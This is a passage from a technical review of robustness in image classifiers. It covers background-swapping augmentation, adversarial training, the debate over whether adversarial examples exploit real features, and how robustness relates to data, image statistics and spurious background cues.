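| Group DRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| CLIP | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |

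Group DRO helped in the one-to-one versions, where the shared background partly breaks the link, but not in the many-to-many versions, where the link is intact. AutoBackSwap improved on standard training in every version except the easiest. Chang and colleagues' method did about as well overall, but it used an outline of the dog in every training image, while AutoBackSwap used coarse marks on 400 images.

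CLIP beat every trained method in three of the six versions, yet on Waterbirds it scored only 31.5% on its worst group. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that large web collections contain many pictures of dogs, with no strong link between these breeds and backgrounds. On Waterbirds, the model may also not have learned which species count as waterbirds. Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6% for a smaller CLIP model on Waterbirds, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the model or the wording of the labels. Instructions can also matter, since Qwen3-VL-Thinking did much worse on Waterbirds when it wasn't told to ignore the background.

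### Removing the object as well as the background

AutoBackSwap develops an idea from Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. They made two altered versions of each training image. A "factual" image $x_{f}$ keeps the object and changes the background. A "counterfactual" image $x_{cf}$ keeps the background and replaces the object, so the original label $y$ is no longer correct. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

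$$L = -\log P(y \mid x)\; -\; \log P(y \mid x_{f})\; -\; \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x_{cf})\big)$$

The last term grows when the model still answers "waterbird" after the bird has gone. On Waterbirds, the two kinds of image had different effects. The table gives accuracy on test images whose background matches the bird and on those where it doesn't:

| Training images | Matching background (%) | Misleading background (%) |
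|---|---|---|
| Original only | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| With factual images | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| With counterfactual images | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| With both | 94.8 | 89.6 |

Chang and colleagues also tested the method on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, which have real backgrounds. They used a score on which guessing gets 50 and a perfect classifier gets 100. At new sites, adding both kinds of image raised the score from 70.2 to 72.3, a gain no larger than the variation between training runs. The best of the many combinations they tried scored 74.0, using counterfactual images and a penalty on the model's sensitivity to pixels outside the animal's bounding box.

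That penalty is also popular on its own, but making a model focus on the object doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On Waterbirds, the strongest penalty concentrated the model's sensitivity on the bird more than any other method compared, yet accuracy on misleading backgrounds was 72.4%, lower than with standard training. A heat map that highlights the bird is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using the background.

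### Training on counterfactuals with the wrong label

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) creates counterfactual images by combining several factors, each with a randomly chosen class, and trains a classifier to predict the class of just one factor.

A stranger approach comes from Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*. They start with an ordinary trained classifier and choose a random target label $\tilde{y}$ for each training image $x$. They then search for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

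$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,L(x',\tilde{y}) - \tau\,\hat{q}(x',\tilde{y}) + \beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_0 .$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the classifier towards the target label. The third favours images that look typical of the target class, according to an estimate $\hat{q}$ of how common such images are. The last reduces the number of values that change. The constants $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the terms. A new classifier then learns only from the altered images, with the target labels treated as correct, although people would call most of those labels wrong.

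This can work because the target labels are random, so the original bird and background no longer predict the label and only the alteration does. On unaltered Waterbirds test images with their true labels, the new classifier scored 76.1% on the worst group, compared with 65.0% for standard training. Its average accuracy was 86.5%, about one point below standard training. With ordinary adversarial perturbations, which need not look typical of any class, worst-group accuracy was 56.6% or 61.7%, depending on the norm.

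The method needs no outlines or background labels, but its 76.1% is well below AutoBackSwap's 93.0%, even allowing for differences in set-up. On a second dataset, which links big dogs with outdoor scenes and small dogs with indoor ones, Sadiku and colleagues claim an advantage over training on adversarial perturbations but not over standard training. They also present heat maps as evidence that the model attends to the animal, but this evidence is weak given what Chang and colleagues found.

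### What background swapping costs

Cutting off part of the object does more harm than leaving some scenery attached. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly when Roder and Schweighofer marked a square as "bird" if it contained at least one pixel of the bird, but fell sharply when they marked only squares that the bird filled completely. On a set of vehicle pictures they generated for the paper, exact outlines raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%, compared with 9.5% for standard training.

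The quality of the filled-in background mattered less on Waterbirds, where filling the hole with scrambled pixels from the rest of the scene did only about two points worse than using the image generator. But a visible filling can become a new shortcut. In one experiment on ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues covered the object with repeated tiles of background and trained the network not to give the original label. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, but accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class fell from 71.0% to 58.8%. Those test images also have tiled backgrounds, so the network had probably learned to treat tiled scenery from a class as a sign that the class was absent. The outline of a hole can also reveal the object, so the researchers removed a whole rectangle.

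If every training image is a composite, the pasted edges don't help a model predict the label, but the images still differ from real photographs. Testing on Waterbirds can't measure the effect of this difference, because its test images are also composites. The Spawrious and vehicle images have no pasted edges, but they are synthetic. Only the camera-trap images in these experiments have real backgrounds, and the gains were smallest on them.

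Ignoring the background also lowers accuracy when the background is informative. In Chang and colleagues' Waterbirds results, using both kinds of altered image lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on matching backgrounds and raised it by 13.5 points on misleading ones. If 95% of the pictures in use had matching backgrounds, as in training, the altered images would roughly double the model's error rate, from 2.7% to 5.5%. They would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of the pictures had misleading backgrounds. A developer who expects an attacker to choose the background might use them anyway. AutoBackSwap also does not alter spurious features on the object itself, as Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge.

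### Whether augmentation helps against small perturbations

None of these experiments measured accuracy under attacks with a small perturbation budget. Chang and colleagues did use such an attack to make training images, changing only the background in the direction that most increased the loss. This slightly improved results at new camera-trap sites, but on Waterbirds it lowered accuracy on misleading backgrounds from 76.1% to 69.3%.

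Research on attacks has mostly tested generic augmentation. Several groups had found that it added nothing to adversarial training until Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a way to make it work. They started from a problem called robust overfitting: partway through adversarial training, accuracy under attack begins to fall on test images while it continues to rise on training images. CutMix prevented the fall but did not raise the peak. The gain came when they combined it with weight averaging, which keeps a running average $\theta'$ of the network's weights $\theta$ and uses the average for testing:

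$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta, \qquad \tau = 0.999.$$

On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, one network had these robust accuracies:

| Augmentation during adversarial training | Robust accuracy with weight averaging (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.7 |
| Random shifts (padding and cropping) | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 57.5 |

CutMix raised a larger network's robust accuracy from 57.1% to 60.1% and its ordinary accuracy from 85.3% to 87.3%. MixUp added less than one point on the smaller network. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp, by blending two pictures, destroys fine local detail that a robust network needs, while CutMix keeps that detail within each patch.

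In their explanation, averaging works like a vote among versions of the network from different moments in training. With CutMix, three such versions had about the same robust accuracy, but out of 10,000 images, each failed on an average of 888 that the other two both got right. Without CutMix, the later versions get worse, and including them makes the average worse.

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, objected that researchers had nearly always tested new augmentations together with classical ones, such as flips and rotations, and at a single setting. They tested MixUp, a variant called Manifold MixUp, CutMix, Cutout (which blanks out part of a picture) and images generated by a diffusion model. They applied each to between 10% and 100% of the training images, with and without classical augmentation. None of the networks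 were adversarially trained.

Used alone, MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix made networks easier to attack than no augmentation did, and applying them to more images made this worse. Cutout was slightly harmful, and the generated images made little difference. Every method improved robustness when combined with flips, rotations and colour changes, but those classical changes gave a large improvement by themselves. Testing only the combination could therefore make CutMix appear responsible for a gain that came from the classical changes.

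The two papers' results on CutMix are compatible, because one used adversarial training and the other did not. Rebuffi and colleagues' baseline already included random shifts, so the shifts can't explain CutMix's three-point gain. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also used smaller attacks, with an l-infinity budget of 1/255, an eighth of Rebuffi and colleagues'. Even these attacks fooled their CIFAR-10 networks on roughly half of the test images or more, whatever the augmentation.

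## Small perturbations, fragile features and adversarial training

Changing each pixel by 1/255 fools many networks, even though the cow, the grass and the correct label stay the same. One explanation is that pictures contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice, and that networks learn to use them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined and tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

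They define a feature $\phi$ as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

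A fragile feature, which Ilyas and colleagues call "non-robust", helps to predict an image's class, but an attacker can make it misleading with small changes to the image. For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose each number is on average 0.01 above a shared baseline in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single number is almost no help in identifying the class, but the average of all 3,072 identifies it 99.7% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 can shift every number by about 0.031, three times the 0.01 offset, and reverse the answer almost every time.

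A fragile feature is not necessarily spurious. It may come from the animal itself and predict the label in every scene, and standard training uses it despite its fragility.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether fragile features exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such features pointed to the right answer:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
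2. For each training image, they chose a target class and searched for a small change that made the network give that class as its answer.
3. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label. A person would see, say, a cat labelled "deer".
4. They trained a new network on the altered images alone, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose each target class at random, so the visible content had no relation to the label. In another, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that learned from the visible content would then classify real cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

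| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is stronger evidence than the higher score from the random version. In the random version, the search may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and a network can get a little accuracy from those. The fixed rule rules out this explanation because the visible features still point to the original class.

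In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. They altered unrelated pictures until the features an adversarially trained network computed for them matched those it computed for the training images. Standard training on the altered pictures produced a network with good accuracy both on ordinary test images and under attack. When they used a network with standard training to make the pictures instead, the new network did well on ordinary images but had almost no robustness. The data therefore affected robustness even when the training method stayed the same.

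The account also explains transfer attacks. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Attacks that carry no useful feature

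*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples do not use features of this kind. The usual search for an adversarial example follows the network's gradient towards the target class, which may add real features of that class to the image. For example, if the target is "plane", the search may make a picture of a dog bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky.

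Nakkiran changed the search so that it had to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the correct answer. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule:

| Search | Norm | Attacks that also fooled a new network (%) | Accuracy after training on the altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | l-infinity | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| Nakkiran's | l-infinity | 0.8 | 2.5 |
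| Usual | l2 | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Nakkiran's | l2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the original network about 99% of the time, but a new network learned nothing useful from them about the correct labels. It learned from the visible content instead, and gave the shifted label for 71–76% of test images.

He also built a task without fragile features, in which a network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones. The images had slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule solves this task even under very large perturbations. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting to the wrong labels had created the weakness.

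In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples use real features, not that all do or that the dataset is the only cause. Because some do, they argued, removing faults such as overfitting will not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's results fit their explanation of transfer, since the attacks that taught a new network nothing also failed to fool a new network.

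### Whether fragile features are real features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned what the relabelling experiment had established. A backdoor trigger also predicts the label in the data that contains it, so being useful for classification may not be enough to make a feature real. They proposed that a real feature should help under several ways of learning, including some without labels.

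They made "robust" and "fragile" versions of CIFAR-10 by altering images until they matched the learned features of an adversarially trained network or of one with standard training. They then trained networks on each version in four ways:

- standard supervised training with labels;
- contrastive learning, which gives similar features to altered copies of one image;
- masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches;
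- diffusion, which removes noise from images.

After training with each of the four methods, a simple linear classifier used the learned features to predict the label. Li and colleagues divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. The lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the fragile one. The fragile version worked well only with supervised training. Adversarial examples made for one method also rarely fooled networks trained with another. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

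Both versions came from supervised networks, but only the robust one carried over to the other methods, so the origin of the images can't fully explain the fragile version's failure. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust version with the other methods had hardly any robustness, and even the supervised one did poorly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. They suggest that features extracted this way may not be enough to make a network robust.

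The experiments are compatible. Usual attacks alter patterns that help a supervised classifier on new images, while Nakkiran's attacks do not alter such patterns. These patterns help other ways of learning much less. Researchers still disagree about whether such a pattern should be called a feature and how much of the weakness it explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause in its title. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and interfere.

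### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains on the worst permitted change to each image, discourages a network from relying on fragile features. Nobody can compute that change exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one step of the search as

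$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

They use a budget of 8/255 and a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255. The search begins with a random change $\delta^0$ within the budget. The training program then does the following:

1. It runs the network on the altered image and computes the gradient, which indicates for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
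2. It moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, however large or small the gradient is.
3. It cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. If a value already stood 7/255 above the original, the step would take it to 9/255, so the program sets it to 8/255. If a value stood 3/255 below, it moves to 1/255 below and needs no correction.

After ten such steps, the program adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Ten steps can move a value by 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. The program repeats the search for every batch because the worst change depends on the current weights. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step then takes about nine times as much computation.

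A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack. In a late-2020 version of its CIFAR-10 list, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a network with standard training scored 94.78% on ordinary images and 0.00% under attack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.14% on ordinary images and 44.04% under attack. Four published defences kept less than 2% accuracy under attack.

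### Why robustness can require more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10. The network learned to classify the training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. They suspected that the network had too few training examples to learn a robust rule.

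They proved that this can happen in a simple setting called the Gaussian model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a point in $d$ dimensions scattered around one of two opposite centres:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\;\sigma^2 I), \qquad \lVert\theta^*\rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}.$$

Here $c$ is a small constant. In this setting, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary data. The classifier takes $yx$ as its weights and answers with the sign of the weighted sum. When $\sigma$ is at the top of this range, the number of examples $n$ needed for robust accuracy with an l-infinity budget $\epsilon$ satisfies

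$$\frac{c_1}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c_2,$$

for budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit allows, no learning method does noticeably better under attack than guessing.

A rough calculation shows where $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Averaging $n$ examples gives each dimension a weight with a signal of about 1 and noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The signals add up to a score of about $d$ in favour of the correct class. An attacker shifts each dimension by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so noisy weights help the attacker as much as correct ones. When noise dominates, the attack lowers the score by about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This stays below $d$ only if $n$ exceeds $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. On unperturbed data, the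 noise in different dimensions mostly cancels out, so one example can be enough.

The number of examples needed quadruples when the budget doubles, and doubles when the number of dimensions quadruples. The constants are unspecified, so the bound can't be used to calculate how many photographs a real dataset needs. The proof of the lower limit uses only one fixed change per class, chosen without looking at the classifier, so the same requirement applies to a worst-case distribution shift with no attacker.

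How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every input value is $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes small perturbations, so it needs no more data to be robust than to classify unperturbed inputs. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, and rounding their pixel values greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness.

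### The same pictures with different pixel values

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) shows that two equally easy tasks can differ greatly in how robust a classifier can be. Suppose every pixel value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether a particular value exceeds one half, and in the other, on whether the average of all the values does. A perfect classifier exists for both, but if there are 3,072 values and an attacker can change each by up to 8/255, the attacker can fool it on about 6% of inputs in the single-value task and at least 92% in the averaging task. The average almost always lies close to one half, so a small shift in every value is enough to change the label.

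They then altered real datasets in ways that left the objects recognisable. One method, saturation, pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat{x}^{(p)} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac12.$$

At $p=2$ the image stays the same. At $p=16$, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.09 and 0.91. For each level of saturation, Ding and colleagues trained new networks and tested them on images saturated to that same level, so there was no distribution shift between training and testing.

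With standard training on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy hardly changed up to level 16. With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pulling the values towards grey instead, at $p=1$, reduced robust accuracy to 33.0%. Changing the brightness of the images also greatly affected robust accuracy but barely affected accuracy with standard training. A robustness score from one dataset may therefore not apply to pictures of the same things taken with different camera settings.

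Two harder relatives of MNIST differ in the same way. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and Ding and colleagues made a version that keeps only the outlines:

| Dataset | Standard training, ordinary accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, ordinary accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Outlines only | 88.3 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

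The outlines are harder to classify in ordinary conditions but much easier to classify robustly.

Saturating images is not a defence by itself. In these tests, the attacker altered the images after saturation. An attacker who could alter them beforehand would benefit from saturation, because it can amplify small changes. At saturation level 16, raising a mid-grey pixel by 8/255 beforehand moves its saturated value from 0.5 to about 0.85.

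Ding and colleagues could not fully explain the effect. Saturation leaves an attacker less room to change pixel values between 0 and 1, but allowing changes outside that range made no difference. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, which is associated with higher robustness, but robustness still differed between versions of MNIST rescaled so that the classes were equally far apart. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was still rising with more training data when they reached the full training set, so additional data seemed likely to help.

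### Unlabelled and generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training images, and labelling more is expensive. However, part of robustness doesn't depend on labels. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\Pr[f(x)\neq y]\;+\;\Pr[\,\exists\,\delta\in S:\, f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\,].$$

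The last term is the chance that an attacker can change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. It does not contain the label $y$, so a developer can reduce it using unlabelled images.

Several groups found that unlabelled data can improve adversarial robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, for a mixture of Gaussians, unlabelled data can make robust classification almost as easy as ordinary classification. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' bound, because robust classification still needs the extra examples, just not their labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to 4,000 labelled ones gave over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images. Unselected images from a large web collection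 also helped.

On RobustBench's late-2020 list, the network from that paper scored 56.03% under attack, and the one from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) scored 59.53%. Networks trained on extra data took the five highest places. One large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, appears twice, scoring 57.14% under attack without extra data and 65.87% with it. Its accuracy on ordinary images was also higher with extra data, at 91.10% compared with 85.29%.

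Researchers next tried training with generated images. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 this way in 2021. Its score on Codesota's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a list of published scores, is 66.11%, slightly above the best score with extra real images a year earlier. By 2023, the best score on the list was 71.07%.

Generated images can remedy the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues described, but they can't remove a link between cows and grass in the training data, because a generator trained on biased pictures would probably reproduce the bias.

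### How far more data can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network, the number of generated images and their quality. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images from several generators. They measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. With $N$ parameters and $D$ images, their formula for the loss is

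$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality. Better images therefore make each addition to the dataset more useful and also lower the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

Image quality also affects how best to use more computing power. With poor images (an FID of 35.54), their fits suggest using ten times as much computing power to train a network about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as many images. With good images (an FID of 1.76), they suggest a network about 3.6 times as large and about 2.7 times as many images.

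Using these results, they trained a network on 300 million generated images and reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the previous best. The list Codesota retrieved in April 2026 still had 71.07% in first place and omitted this network, so it is not a reliable guide to the current leaders.

The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect images and computing power. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The 74% network took a little over $10^{21}$ calculations, so the forecast extends almost a billionfold beyond the experiments and could be badly wrong.

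Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling in a small study with people. They showed participants altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would score about 90% on the whole altered test set. In the other 10% or so, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted, as with one horse that people no longer recognised as a horse. The network was wrong on about 26% of altered images, so people would probably also misclassify around two-fifths of the images it got wrong. Counting these shared errors as failures makes the network appear further from human performance than it is. The researchers recommend attacks that keep the original label valid.

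A robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 is discouraging for larger systems, because CIFAR-10 is a simple dataset. Training models that combine images and language already takes a lot of compute, and adversarial training adds an attack at each step. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that increasing the scale is not enough, and that the problem needs more efficient training methods and better architectures. Small perturbations still fool newer systems, such as the robot policies that *ADVLA* attacked in 2025.

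### Why training against one attack may not help against another

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes within one set $S$, but another kind of attack may use changes outside it. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench limits changes to 8/255 (about 0.031) in the l-infinity norm or 0.5 in the l2 norm, and neither of these sets contains the other. An l-infinity attack that changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. An l2 attack can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the l-infinity limit.

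A classifier can be robust to the l-infinity attack but not the l2 attack, or the reverse. One simple classifier uses a single input value, which is always at least 0.4 from the threshold between the classes. The l2 attack can move this value far enough to change the class, but the l-infinity attack can't. Another classifier uses the average of all 3,072 values, which is always 0.03 from the threshold. The l-infinity attack succeeds against it because it moves the average by 0.031, while the l2 attack can move it by only about 0.009. Adversarial training would therefore favour the single-value classifier if it used the l-infinity attack, and the average if it used the l2 attack.

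In a related result for a Gaussian model, Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against an l2 attacker makes the classifier less sensitive in directions where a small l2 change would have a large effect, even if those directions are useful for ordinary classification. They describe the choice of attack as a preference that the developer imposes on the network, so a different norm would impose a different preference.

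Ding and colleagues wrote in 2019 that PGD training worked fairly well against l-infinity attacks but that training against other kinds was an open question. RobustBench ranks l-infinity and l-2 robustness separately, and several methods appear on both lists with different networks. Attacks outside both norms differ even more from what the network trained on. For example, Zimmerli and colleagues' masks protected better against new shapes than new colours. Xiao and colleagues found that training on small perturbations did not narrow the background gap.

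### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

When training examples are few, adversarial training can make a network less robust even to the attack used in training. Clarysse and colleagues showed this for directed attacks, which hide or weaken the information that identifies an object but leave it recognisable to a person. Examples include covering part of an animal with a black square, blurring a moving bird or darkening the picture.

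In their mathematical model, the first number in each input is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, so it determines the label. The other $d-1$ numbers are random noise. The attacker can move the first number towards the other class by up to $\epsilon$, which is less than $r/2$, so a classifier that used only the first number would never make a mistake, with or without the attack.

With fewer training examples than noise dimensions, the noise happens to separate the training examples too, just as memorised details can. Training until the margin is as large as possible gives the first number and the noise weights in the proportion

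$$(r - 2\epsilon) \,:\, 2\tilde\gamma,$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ depends on how well the noise separates the training examples. Adversarial training moves every example towards the boundary along the first dimension, which makes the core feature seem less informative. With $r = 12$, training against an attack of $\epsilon = 4.5$ reduces $r - 2\epsilon$ from 12 to 3, so the classifier gives the core feature a quarter as much weight relative to the noise.

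The resulting classifier is less sensitive to the attack because it relies less on the number that the attacker changes, but it makes many more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Clarysse and colleagues proved that in this setting the added mistakes outweigh the reduced sensitivity, so allowing larger perturbations during training always raises the error under attack.

They found the same pattern in image networks. When an attacker could place a 2-by-2-pixel black square on CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training gave a higher error under attack than standard training on small subsets of the data, but a lower error with enough examples. They also tested blurring and darkening on Waterbirds, where an attack on the bird leaves the background intact. The result applies to visible changes that remove information about the object, and does not mean that adversarial training fails against the faint perturbations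 in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. A developer with a few hundred photographs who expects someone to cover part of the object has reason to compare both kinds of training before choosing one.

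## Where adversarial robustness and robustness to new backgrounds conflict

Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a small perturbation can reverse. A forest or lake behind a bird may survive such a perturbation better than the details of the bird, so adversarial training could make the network rely more on the background. In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues supported this idea with a mathematical model and tests on publicly available networks. This idea contradicted a common view that networks are easy to attack because they use spurious features.

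### Why an attack can make a spurious feature more useful

In the model, a set of features $X$ determines a number $Y$, apart from some random noise $W$:

$$Y = \langle X,\theta^{*}\rangle + W.$$

The features follow a normal distribution, and the true weights $\theta^{*}$ are zero for every spurious feature. With unlimited data, standard training finds these weights, so the model does not use the spurious features, however strongly they correlate with the core ones.

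Now let an attacker change the features by up to $\epsilon$, measured in the $\ell_p$ norm. Moayeri and colleagues proved that weights $\theta$ then have an average squared error of

$$L = (1-c^2)\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error without an attack, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is the dual norm of the weights. The attacker can move the prediction by at most the budget times this norm. The dual norm is the l2 length of the weights for an l2 attack, their l1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) for an l-infinity attack, and the largest absolute weight for an l1 attack. Adversarial training therefore trades a slightly larger error without an attack for a smaller dual norm.

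Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 between them. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the budget is 0.5. Splitting the weight equally between the features gives these errors:

| Weights (core, spurious) | l2 norm | l1 norm | Error without attack | Error under l2 attack | Error under l-infinity attack |
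|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.209 | 0.363 |

Using the spurious feature cuts the error against an l2 attacker by more than a third, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between two features. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by the full 0.5, so splitting the weight between them doesn't improve robustness and slightly increases the error on unperturbed inputs.

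The result for l-infinity changes if the spurious feature's values are three times as large. A weight of 0.17 on it then has the same effect as 0.5 did at the original scale. The l1 norm falls to 0.67 and the error under attack to 0.191, so l-infinity training also favours the spurious feature. If the correlation later disappears, the weights that use both features have an ordinary error of 0.51, while the core feature alone still gives 0.01.

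Moayeri and colleagues simulated a version with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious features as their share of the squared weights. This share rose with the attack budget under l1 and l2 attacks, but under l-infinity attacks it rose only when they scaled up the spurious features. With very large l1 budgets, training spreads the weight evenly across features, so the share approaches the proportion of features that are spurious.

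The proof assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits a bird and its background better than a bird and its colour. It also assumes unlimited data. Real networks trained in the standard way already use backgrounds, whereas standard training in this theoretical model gives a solution that doesn't use them. The theory can therefore explain why adversarial training increases reliance on the background, but not why it might reduce that reliance.

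### Background tests on twenty ResNets

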